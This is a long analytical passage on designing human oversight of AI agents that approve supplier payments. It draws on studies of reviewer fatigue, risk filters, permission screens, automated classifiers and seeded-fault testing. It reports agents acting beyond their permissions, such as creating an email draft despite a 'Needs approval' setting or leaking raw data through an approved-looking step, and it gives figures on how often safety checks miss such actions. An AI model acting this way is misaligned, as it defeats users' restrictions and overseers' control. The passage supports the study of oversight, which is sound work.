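In hospitals, a second check can easily become a formality. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine on children's wards. According to a later review, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of checks were fully independent. In most checks, the second nurse already knew what the first had found, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

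*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, describes a rule that two nurses must sign for each medicine. The researchers called the checks "performative at best". Staff were short of time, and some saw no point in repeating a check on a familiar patient. One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A payment reviewer could reason the same way about a supplier's account number and would nearly always be right.

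*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways for pairs to look for misrouted trains. Among the 198 participants, those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. All participants worked in pairs, so the study doesn't show whether double-checking is better than having one person check.

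People can loaf even when they work separately, as the partners in the chemical plant experiment did. In Cymek's 2018 study, telling people that they would receive feedback on their individual performance helped. They then checked about as much as people working alone, and two people found more failures than one.

This conflicts with Hackman's description of a good group, in which feedback depends on the group's results. The payment group could use both group and individual feedback. Members would share the results that depend on all of them, such as losses and supplier complaints, while each reviewer would also learn which faulty payments they had approved. The company should be careful about tying pay to these individual records. Hackman notes that members sometimes keep their expertise to themselves because it gives them status, and competing for a bonus would give them another reason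 to do so.

### When the other checker is a machine

Even a single reviewer in a sense shares the work with the agent, which has already processed the payment. In *Lean back or lean in* (2023), 42 students looked for defects on pictures of circuit boards. Half received boards that a robot had apparently inspected and marked. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the task, then missed five in the last quarter. People working with the robot found 3.3 of these five on average, compared with 4.2 for people working alone.

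Both groups looked over almost all of each board. The researchers suspect that people with a robot partner looked less attentively, which mouse-movement records would not show. The low-prevalence effect could also explain the result, because people working alone had 96 defects to find, while those with a robot partner had only five left to find. Under either explanation, agents' accuracy can make people worse at checking them, whether those people work alone or in a group.

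Some of this reliance may come from how people divide work with a machine. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to create advertisements with another person or with an AI agent that could edit text and choose pictures. People with an AI partner delegated 17% more work and made 73% fewer direct text edits. They also produced 50% more advertisements per worker, with better text, so some of the reduced editing was probably sensible. Ju and Aral point out that people hesitate to overburden a human colleague, whereas handing work to an AI has fewer social drawbacks.

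In pairs of people, personal conversation was associated with higher productivity, but with an AI partner it was associated with lower productivity and worse advertisements. Members of a payment group would have to build trust with one another and also give the agents plain instructions.

Neither of these experiments tested a group that supervises agents. In one, a single person worked behind a robot, and in the other, one person and one agent made something together. Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of a group and a single person overseeing the same agents. A company that forms a group has to extrapolate from factories, pairs of students and hospital wards, and then measure its own results.

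### A group for the payment agents

With those doubts in mind, the payment group could divide its work into three jobs, which its members exchange every week.

| Job | What it involves | People | Total time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Approving or holding payments, with one reviewer for each | 2 | 7 hours |
| Investigation | Phoning suppliers, asking the warehouse about deliveries and tracing the causes of faults | 1 | 3 hours |
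| Rule-setting | Correcting the agents' instructions and trying them out on old invoices | 1 | 1 hour |

Each reviewer spends three and a half hours on approvals, split into six 35-minute sessions with other work in between. Investigation and rule-setting add four hours a day, at a cost of $160, the same as for four separate supplier owners. The members spend the rest of their time on ordinary accounts work.

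Rotation gives the person who sets the rules a reason to consider the reviewers. Someone who tells the agents to query every small discrepancy this week may have to answer those queries next week. Reviewers who know they will soon be investigating also have a reason to record what looked odd about a payment. The rotating coal team benefited similarly from knowing one another's jobs.

The group can also handle uneven work better. Suppose 1,000 invoices fall due on the last day of the month, and half of them come from one owner's suppliers. At 63 seconds each, that owner would need nearly nine hours. If all four people share the 1,000 invoices equally, each needs about four and a half hours. All four can also learn from every fraud, but only if they set aside time to go through the case together.

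Rotation shouldn't be automatic. A new member could review ordinary invoices and sit in on investigations before setting any rules, and the group could leave the most difficult suppliers to whoever knows them best.

A larger company might have several such groups and move people between them to spread what they learn. In the factory that Charles studied, managers moved some employees between teams. Those who moved kept more of the earlier gains in teamwork and in the range of their jobs than those who stayed, but their satisfaction and well-being declined more. Asking for volunteers might lessen that decline.

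### Who may approve a payment

Companies often require that the person who starts a transaction, or benefits from it, does not also approve it. Accountants call this separation of duties. It makes theft harder and also guards against honest mistakes. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* explains that someone who both prepares and checks a medicine is likely to see what they expect.

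A group that shares everything can easily break this rule. Someone might confirm a supplier's new account number as the investigator on Friday, then approve a payment into that account as a reviewer on Monday. The company should therefore apply the rule to each payment rather than to each week's job. The approval software could send a payment only to members who had no part in preparing it or in changing the supplier's details. In a group of four, at least two members will usually be available.

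Agents create a less obvious version of the problem, because whoever writes an agent's instructions helps to prepare every payment that follows from them. Suppose this person tells the agents to accept a new account number if the email comes from the supplier's usual address. A fraudster who has broken into the supplier's mailbox can then redirect its payments. If the same person later reviews a redirected payment, it will look correct to them because it follows a rule they considered sensible. Adding a second agent as approver would not separate the duties if the same person instructs both.

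The company can't bar everyone who has written a rule from reviewing, because after a few months that would exclude the whole group. But it can require another member to approve each change before the agents use it. That member should check that the new rule does what its author intended and also try to think of a payment that the rule would wrongly let through.

Shared bonuses raise a harder problem. If the group earns a bonus for paying suppliers on time, every member benefits whenever anyone approves a payment, so no reviewer from the group can satisfy the rule. The company could leave speed out of the bonus and deduct losses discovered later. It could also have someone outside the group approve the few actions that could do the most damage, such as changing a supplier's bank details or raising the limit on what agents may pay without review.

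An outsider knows less about the suppliers, which is a reason to keep this list short. The outsider also needs to find the evidence independently, for example by phoning the supplier on the number in the original contract. A note saying that the group has already confirmed the account can bias the outsider's check, just as hearing the dose from a colleague can bias a nurse's.

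## Choosing which decisions reach a person

The payment group reviews 400 payments a day however its members divide the work, and nearly all of those payments are sound. The company could release most payments without human approval and have its reviewers check only the rest. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes overseeing many agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention. If attention runs down with use, each sound payment a person reviews makes them slightly worse at catching the next faulty one.

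### A reviewer with limited capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts this idea into a formula. The reviewer is fully reliable up to a capacity of C reviews and then gets worse:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far, and r is the chance that the reviewer catches a fault at that point. After C reviews, each further review lowers r by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

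Suppose a single reviewer at the payment desk has a capacity of 50. They catch every fault in the first 50 payments, decline to 20% by the 90th, and review the other 310 at that level. The reliabilities from the 51st to the 90th payment add up to 23.6, so the average over the day is

(50 + 23.6 + 310 · 0.2) / 400 ≈ 34%

If the four faults are spread evenly through the queue, the reviewer catches about 1.4 of them.

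Now suppose software scores each payment for risk and sends the reviewer only the 100 riskiest, which contain three of the four faults. The reviewer's average reliability rises to about 76%, so they catch about 2.3 of those three. The fourth goes out unreviewed, but the company still catches almost one more fault a day than before, with a quarter of the work.

The table extends the example with invented figures for how well the filter ranks payments.

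| Payments sent to the reviewer | Faults among them | Average reliability | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 76% | 2.3 |
| 200 | 3.6 | 48% | 1.7 |
| 400 | 4.0 | 34% | 1.4 |

With a poor filter, the reviewer would catch fewer faults than by reviewing every payment. If the filter picked 100 payments at random, they would contain one of the four faults on average, and the reviewer would catch about 0.8. To do better than a full review, the 100 payments have to contain at least 1.8 of the faults on average.

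### How much depends on the assumed curve

Turan assumed this curve rather than measuring it, and even a fresh reviewer misses some faults. If the payment reviewer catches 75% of faults when fresh and declines in proportion, they still catch more with the filter, though the totals fall to 1.7 faults for the filtered 100 payments and 1.0 for all 400.

The 20% floor matters more, because if the reviewer's detection rate never dropped below 80%, they would catch 3.3 faults by reviewing everything and only 2.7 with the filter. It's hard to say which floor is more realistic. Detection fell by only about a tenth in the first half hour of Mackworth's clock test, but by more than two thirds after 50 prompts in Anthropic's experiment. The early and late figures in Anthropic's experiment came from different people, though.

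The formula also ignores recovery during breaks. If a break restored the reviewer completely, eight sessions of 50 payments would catch all four faults without a filter. Nobody recovers that well, but the payment group's 35-minute sessions hold only about 33 payments each, so its members might together manage many more than 100 a day. However, the formula also ignores a benefit of the filter, which raises the base rate of faults from 1% to 3%. Reviewers should then miss a smaller share of the faults they see, since people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

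### Turan's simulation

Turan applied the curve to 125 deliberately difficult actions that a coding agent might take. A language model scored each action for risk, and the simulation sent those that scored above a threshold to the simulated reviewer, who tires. The table shows what share of dangerous actions got through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
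|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed curve. The percentages would also be a bad guide for a payment desk, because Turan judged that about two thirds of the 125 actions should go to a person for approval or be blocked by the system. The best share to escalate could be far lower where 1% of requests are faulty.

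Turan also had a language model label the actions while playing three reviewers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The three agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Some of this disagreement arose because Turan instructed the three to have different attitudes, so it doesn't show how much real reviewers would differ. But a company still has to decide how cautious to be before it can set a filter's threshold.

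Payments are partly outside the scope Turan intended. When the correct answer eventually becomes known, as with bank fraud, Turan recommends checking the person's and the software's predictions against it and using whichever predicts better. A software search would probably be better than a person at finding duplicate invoices. Reviewers get tired either way, so designers still have to decide what to send them.

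### Ranking requests by what a person can add

Ranking payments by risk alone can waste reviewers' attention on those where a review achieves little. A team can also rank the queue by the expected saving from a review, p · d · L, as these invented cases show.

| Payment | p | d | L | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small invoice from a careless supplier | 10% | 75% | $300 | $22.50 |
| Large invoice from a reliable supplier | 0.2% | 50% | $50,000 | $50 |
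| Recently changed account, checked on screen | 5% | 2% | $20,000 | $20 |
| Recently changed account, checked by phone | 5% | 80% | $20,000 | $800 |

A person should review the large invoice first, even though the small one is the most likely to be faulty. A person should also check the changed account, but without relying on the approval screen, where a fraudster's account number may match the supplier file. Turan suggests a rule of this sort as future work, based on the expected benefit of a review and the reviewer's remaining attention.

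Someone also has to enforce the limit on reviewers' workload. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, at each level of risk, over a given period. When requests exceed it, the company should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Otherwise the reviewer has to keep up with the agents by reading less.

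### How often an agent should stop

Designers also have to decide how many steps an agent should take on a long task before it asks for confirmation. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. When a result looked wrong, people usually went back to the start, looked for the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from there. An early error therefore wasted a lot of work if nobody checked until the end.

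A simplified version of their model shows the trade-off. If a task has n steps and each is correct with probability p, the expected number of steps to redo after a single check at the end is

n − (p + p² + … + pⁿ)

The term in brackets is the number of steps the agent can expect to complete before its first error. In a ten-step task at 90% accuracy per step, the agent has to redo about 4.1 steps on average. An extra check after step five reduces this to about 2.6, or 1.3 for each half of the task. If each step takes 20 seconds and a check takes 10, the extra check saves about 30 seconds of rework. At 99% accuracy it saves less than 5 seconds, so it isn't worth making.

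The full model also includes the time people spend finding the error and the chance that the agent fails again. It works backwards from the last step to find the fastest schedule of checks. In an experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. They finished 13.5% faster with the model's schedule than with one check at the end, and 39 of them preferred it. Almost all the benefit came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. Tasks with late errors took 4.5% longer.

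Zhou and colleagues scheduled checks to minimise time rather than harm. In their simulation of a 16-step task, the schedule shrank to a single check at the end once each step was 99% reliable. A final check is sensible for editing a photograph, but it comes too late if the agent emailed a customer at step 12. Zhou and colleagues suggest that designers could add mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

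The model also assumes that a user who looks at a faulty result will notice the fault. Participants had good reason to look carefully, because six of their seven trials contained an error. In the earlier study, where people chose how to search, they missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

People weren't very reliable at judging when to check an agent's work. They wanted fewer confirmations for tasks that seemed simple, such as filling a shopping cart, although agents often got these wrong. A company would do better to base the frequency of confirmations on measured error rates.

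### Approving a consequence

Several harmless-looking steps can add up to something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks for permission to send the file, report.csv, to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

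Hossain and colleagues designed a screen that quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact action and the combined effect: sending the attachment, which came from raw invoice rows, would pass those rows to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that statement, and is left to judge whether the action breaks the restriction.

In the test, 80 volunteers each used one of four screens to decide on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restriction.

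| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People with the consequence screen rejected more actions, both allowed and forbidden, but they were also better at telling the two apart. By the standard formula, their sensitivity was about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for people who saw only a short description. Most of the gain came from having more information. The last two screens contained the same facts, and after adjustment, people with the consequence screen approved 7.9 percentage points fewer forbidden actions (95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more). Organising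 the facts around the consequence may therefore have helped a lot or not at all. It made no difference for violations that depended on several linked steps, since people approved 7 of 30 of these with either screen.

The better screen takes twice as long to review as the short description, so in a little under an hour a reviewer can handle 200 payments with short descriptions or 100 with consequences. With the filter from the earlier table, the 200 payments contain 3.6 faults and the 100 payments contain 3. If the detection rates from the experiment carried over, the reviewer would catch 45% of the faults with short descriptions, or 1.6, and 76% with consequences, or 2.3. Without a filter, the reviewer would catch slightly more faults with short descriptions (0.9 against 0.8) because they get through more payments. A slower, better review therefore helps mainly when a filter has already selected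 the payments.

Both rates would probably be lower at a real payment desk, where far fewer than half of the requests are faulty.

### Plans, batches, irreversible actions and exceptions

A company can also save attention by changing what each approval covers.

| What the person approves | When it works well | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | The user knows what they want and the agent keeps to the plan | A harmful command that carries out a sensible step |
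| A batch of similar actions | Comparing the items reveals the faults | A single bad item among many good ones |
| An irreversible action | Such actions are few and easy to identify | Reversible damage that nobody notices in time |
| An exception | The trigger recognises trouble | Mistakes that look normal |

Batching lets a reviewer at a payment desk release 100 payments with one click. But if 1% of payments are faulty, a batch of 100 contains at least one fault 63% of the time, so a careful reviewer needs to be able to pull out single payments rather than accept or reject the whole batch. Batches also make payments easier to compare. A reviewer is more likely to notice two invoices for the same amount from the same supplier when they are on adjacent lines than when they arrive an hour apart.

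Some users already choose to reserve their approval for irreversible actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, describes two engineers who let Claude Code's automated check handle most of their work but insist on approving messages to other people. A third verifies each action by hand when working on production infrastructure. The vendor picked these success stories, but the exceptions are plausible because a sent email can't be taken back.

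Companies can sometimes make an action reversible for longer. If a payment desk holds its transfers until five o'clock, anyone who notices a problem at noon can still stop the payment. The delay helps only if someone notices the problem in time. A developer can restore a deleted file from a backup, but not if the backup expires before anyone notices the file is missing.

Having a person approve only exceptions takes the least attention, but it depends most on what triggers a review. An agent that stops whenever its confidence is low will still carry out mistakes it makes with high confidence, and Reid and colleagues note that language models often misstate their confidence. The payment desk should therefore add triggers that don't depend on the agent's confidence, such as a new account number or an amount far outside the supplier's usual range.

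### Automated checks as filters

Coding platforms already filter most actions before a person sees them. Claude Code's automated mode, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, lets through actions that only read information, actions covered by users' narrower allow-rules, and edits to files inside the project, which developers can review and undo later. A classifier checks the rest in two passes. The first is fast and errs toward flagging actions, and the second re-examines the flagged ones.

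| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

The second pass reduces wrongful blocks from 85 to 4 per 1,000 harmless actions, but it also lets more harmful actions through. A company with more at stake could send everything the first pass flags to a person, though that would bring back many approval prompts, most of them for harmless actions.

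When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the task. A person gets involved only after repeated blocks. If the agent is running without a user interface, the process stops at that point instead. The person therefore never sees the actions that the check wrongly allows.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that the products tended to either prompt users constantly or rely on an AI reviewer that users could barely see or control. When they set a permission to "Needs approval" in one chatbot, the agent still created an email draft without asking. A coding agent let users switch its AI reviewer on and off, but only for all tools at once.

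Fixed rules are another way to choose which decisions reach a person. A rule that sends every payment above $10,000 to a person works the same way each time, and the people affected can read it. Rules are harder to write for situations nobody has foreseen. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research proposals and found none that combined little effort for the user, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement.

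The monitor in Hossain and colleagues' system can classify an action as allowed, forbidden or, when the record is incomplete, unknown. When it automatically blocked forbidden and unknown actions, the number of test runs with an unauthorised action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest having the monitor allow or block clear cases automatically and send unknown ones to a person, with a statement of what evidence is missing.

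In a separate test with 120 forbidden and 120 legitimate actions, the monitor returned "unknown" for 6 forbidden actions and 2 legitimate ones. A reviewer would have a short queue of mostly real problems. If the monitor had the same rates at a payment desk where 1% of payments were faulty, it would return "unknown" for about seven payments a day, and only one in 34 of those would be faulty. The reviewer would see one fault a week, even though the queue would contain only cases the software couldn't resolve.

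### Whether people should leave routine approval

The main argument for taking people out of routine approval is that they catch little that an automated check misses. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, the automated check caught 89%, and the two combined did barely better than the check alone. Removing the prompts also saves a lot of time. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

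Reflexive approvals may even do harm. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. If a developer trained agents on users' approvals, each careless approval would count as evidence that the action was fine.

Only the user knows the answers to some questions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) without meaning to let the agent overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A more capable model might infer intentions better, but it can't infer facts that nobody has told it, such as that a colleague is still using one of the old branches.

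*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the check on tasks of this kind, where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The miss rate was significantly higher than Anthropic's 17%, particularly because file edits went unchecked. The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, since deliberately ambiguous tasks should produce more misses, but it suggests that the check is weakest where the user's knowledge matters most.

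The check still lets 11% of dangerous commands through, as the developer Simon Willison pointed out. That is a good reason to restrict what agents can access, but a weaker reason to keep the prompts, because Anthropic's testers caught very few of the commands that the check had missed.

Filtering also changes what people know. Mitchell and colleagues argue that when a system seldom needs intervention, its users lose the awareness they need to intervene well. The payment reviewer who sees only the 100 riskiest payments no longer learns what an ordinary invoice looks like, which makes it harder to tell what is odd about a risky one. Because agents are built to handle tasks nobody listed in advance, testing can't reveal every way they might fail. A check designed around known failures may let a new kind of failure through thousands of times before anyone notices.

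This objection is right about skill, but it doesn't justify routine prompts, because someone who clicks "approve" without reading isn't practising anything. Reid and colleagues recommend setting aside a share of decisions for people to make unaided. The payment reviewer could also examine 20 random payments a day from the 300 that the filter releases. One of those 300 is faulty, so the reviewer would see a faulty one about once every 15 working days. That offers almost no protection, but it keeps the reviewer familiar with ordinary payments and gives the company some idea of what the filter lets through.

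More prompts wouldn't solve the problem of consent either. As with the old branches, the agent needs to ask the user what they meant, because no filter can determine that.

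## Designing the review and testing whether it catches errors

Even when a filter picks out the right 100 payments, the company can miss most of the faults among them if the reviewer just reads and accepts the agent's note that everything matches. The company therefore has to decide how the reviewer should check each payment, and then test whether those checks catch the faults.

### Getting reviewers to think first

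People who see a recommendation before forming their own view tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt a quick judgement and make the person reason about the decision. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. The table shows how four designs might work at the payment desk.

| Design | What the reviewer does | How it should help | What could still get through |
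|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | Enters the amount and account number from the documents before seeing the agent's transfer | The agent can't influence the first answer, and a mismatch stands out | A fraudster's account number that is already in the supplier file |
| Delay | Sees the documents 30 seconds before the agent's recommendation | The reviewer has time to form an expectation and compare | Anything, if the reviewer spends the 30 seconds on their phone |
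| Targeted question | Writes down what confirms a new account number | The question directs attention to a likely weak point | A fault that nobody wrote a question about |
| Source evidence | Opens the original email and the delivery record | The reviewer can check the facts without relying on the agent's summary | A fault the reviewer sees but doesn't recognise |

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an early experiment on such designs. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recommended a replacement, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Some people saw the recommendation and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, people had to make their own decision before seeing the recommendation, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button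 to see it. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Recommendation and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people who saw wrong advice still did much worse than people with no AI. The designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so an employer can't use the experiment to choose among them.

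The forcing designs also produced almost no gain across all the meals. People did better when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right. Judging from the averages, they were correct on about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the recommendation at once. This difference could be due to chance, but it would matter at a payment desk, where the agent is right 99% of the time. If both differences carried over to a day's 400 payments, the reviewer would catch about 0.8 more faults and wrongly hold about 20 more sound payments. Clearing those held payments at ten minutes each would take more than three hours. Forcing designs therefore make more sense for the risky payments that a filter has selected.

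Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence for this is mixed. People found these forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system were not statistically significant. People who reported more trust and liking also performed worse when the AI was wrong, but that may just mean that trusting people follow bad advice whatever the design.

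### When explanations help

In the meal experiment, the AI's mistake was always failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Its explanation gave figures for the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour if a different ingredient was replaced. Those figures could be accurate without revealing the mistake. People could find it by comparing the AI's list of recognised ingredients with the photograph, which showed an ingredient missing from the list.

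A payment agent's note that an account number matches the supplier file doesn't help a reviewer catch the error when the file itself is wrong. A better note would include the facts that the number changed on Tuesday after an email and that nobody has phoned the supplier, because the reviewer can act on them. A designer can test an explanation by asking whether it would look any different if the agent were wrong.

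Explanations that fail this test can do harm. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people seldom work through each explanation and instead treat the presence of explanations as a general sign of competence. Mitchell and colleagues cite similar findings that people took fluent writing or citations from language models as a sign of accuracy. An agent that adds three paragraphs of confident explanation to every payment could therefore make its reviewer less careful.

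### Questions about an agent's plan

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested targeted questions on plans that a language model had written. For each of five writing tasks, 214 people reviewed a plan and a matching draft. The researchers had planted one error in each of three plans, such as a missing step or steps in the wrong order.

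One group had to identify the assumptions behind the steps of each plan, a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The first group accepted faulty work least often, and the second accepted it most often. This was the only significant pairwise difference in how often people accepted faulty work, so neither group differed significantly from the control group.

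The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that asking questions helps than that some questions help more than others. It is also unclear why they differed. A language model wrote the assumption questions for each step, while the what-if questions followed a template, so the assumption questions may have worked better simply because they were more specific.

Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, although they did worse with them. A company that chose its review questions by asking reviewers which they liked could easily pick the wrong ones.

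This seems to be the closest anyone has come to planting a dangerous step in an agent's plan. But the errors in these plans led to poor drafts rather than deleted files or lost money, so people may have had less reason to look for them.

### Training people with failures

Telling people that a machine can fail has much less effect than letting them experience a failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 23 engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and suggested repairs, and the students could check it against readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

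The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail. During training, half the students used an aid that raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, while the others used one that worked perfectly.

In the test that followed, the aid first missed a fault after handling nine correctly. Of the students who had only received a warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group seems to have learned from one miss during the test what the others had learned in training. Payment reviewers may not learn this way, because they may never hear about the fraud they approved.

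The training did not help with another kind of failure, wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training, in which people who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more alert to missing alarms. Training for payment reviewers should therefore include both a duplicate that the agent fails to flag and a false note that the bank details match.

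These results partly support the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. Seeing the automation miss problems made people check more during quiet periods, but it didn't stop them from following bad advice.

The experiment also shows how much source evidence can help. Students who recognised that the diagnosis was wrong had checked an average of 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, while those who followed it had checked 49%. But about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to refute it. Putting the evidence on the screen helps people who use and understand it, and a company has to test them to find out how many do.

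### False threats in real luggage

A seeded error is a known fault placed in the work to test whether reviewers catch it. Airports run such tests every day through threat image projection, in which software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the security screener presses the alarm button, the system reveals that the threat was false, and the screener examines the bag again without it. If the screener doesn't respond in time, the system displays a message that they missed a projected image (Hofer and Schwaninger, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*).

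Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed almost 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. These images appeared in about 2.9% of bags. For comparison, the airport also covertly sent people through security with real prohibited items. In 1,184 of these tests, the screeners found 79% of the items.

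Screeners caught a larger share of the projected images than of the real items, so their detection rates for projected images overstated how well they found real items. The rates were still informative about individuals, since a screener whose rate was one standard deviation higher than another's had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item.

One possible reason for the gap is that projected threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images. They judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a bomb that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse.

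Visible flaws mattered little. Another 83 screeners searched the same images for *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), which estimated that the flaws raised the detection rate by only about 1 percentage point. Excluding bags with simple contents lowered the rate by about 10 points. Projected threats therefore seem to be easy to detect mainly because the software often puts them where a terrorist wouldn't.

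A payment company could make its test of reviewers too easy by planting two identical invoices from the same morning. It would do better to copy faults that reviewers missed in the past, because the ones they caught will also be too easy. It also has to make sure the planted payments can't leave the bank if the reviewer approves them.

Some faults have to be planted earlier in the process. Projected images test only how well a screener reads an X-ray, while covert tests can also cover bag searches and pat-downs. At the payment desk, the equivalent is a fake email asking the company to change a supplier's bank details. Unlike a fake payment planted at the final approval screen, the email tests whether the clerk phones the supplier to confirm the change.

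Seeding faults may also improve detection, since people miss a smaller share of faults when faults are more common. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes simulated video surveillance in which people missed about 45% of threats when there were only two in two hours, and 25% when there were more. This is a good reason to seed faults, but the results apply only while the seeding continues, so a company that tests its reviewers for a month and then stops shouldn't expect them to stay as alert.

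### How many seeded faults are enough

Suppose a payment reviewer catches all 30 faults that the company has planted. The reviewer may be perfect, or may miss a few faults in every hundred and have been lucky. If the true miss rate is m and the catches are independent, the chance of catching all 30 is (1 − m)³⁰. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

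(1 − m)³⁰ = 0.05

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After n successes and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 10% here. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Seeded faults, all caught | The reviewer may still miss up to |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

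By the same standard, a reviewer who caught 27 of the 30 planted faults might still miss up to about 24% of faults in actual work. That limit applies only to faults like the planted ones. If five of the 30 were frauds and the rest were duplicates and wrong amounts, a reviewer could catch all 30 and still miss up to 45% of frauds in actual work.

Comparing reviewers takes even more seeded faults. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than luck. On average, it took 125 projected images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough comparison of groups. It took 214 to reach 0.8, the recommended minimum for decisions that affect an individual, and 481 to reach 0.9.

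If the payment group plants four faults a day and its four members share the reviewing equally, each member sees one a day. At that rate, it would take about two years for each member to see 481 faults, and a reviewer's skill could change a lot in that time. The airport's figures are only a rough guide, because reliability depends on how much the reviewers differ. Still, a small group can measure its overall performance much sooner than it can tell which member is best.

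Easy faults make scores harder to compare. Detection of projected images rose over the four years, and the scores became less reliable because so many screeners scored close to the maximum. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. They recommend replacing easy images when average detection approaches 90%.

### What review times and overrides can show

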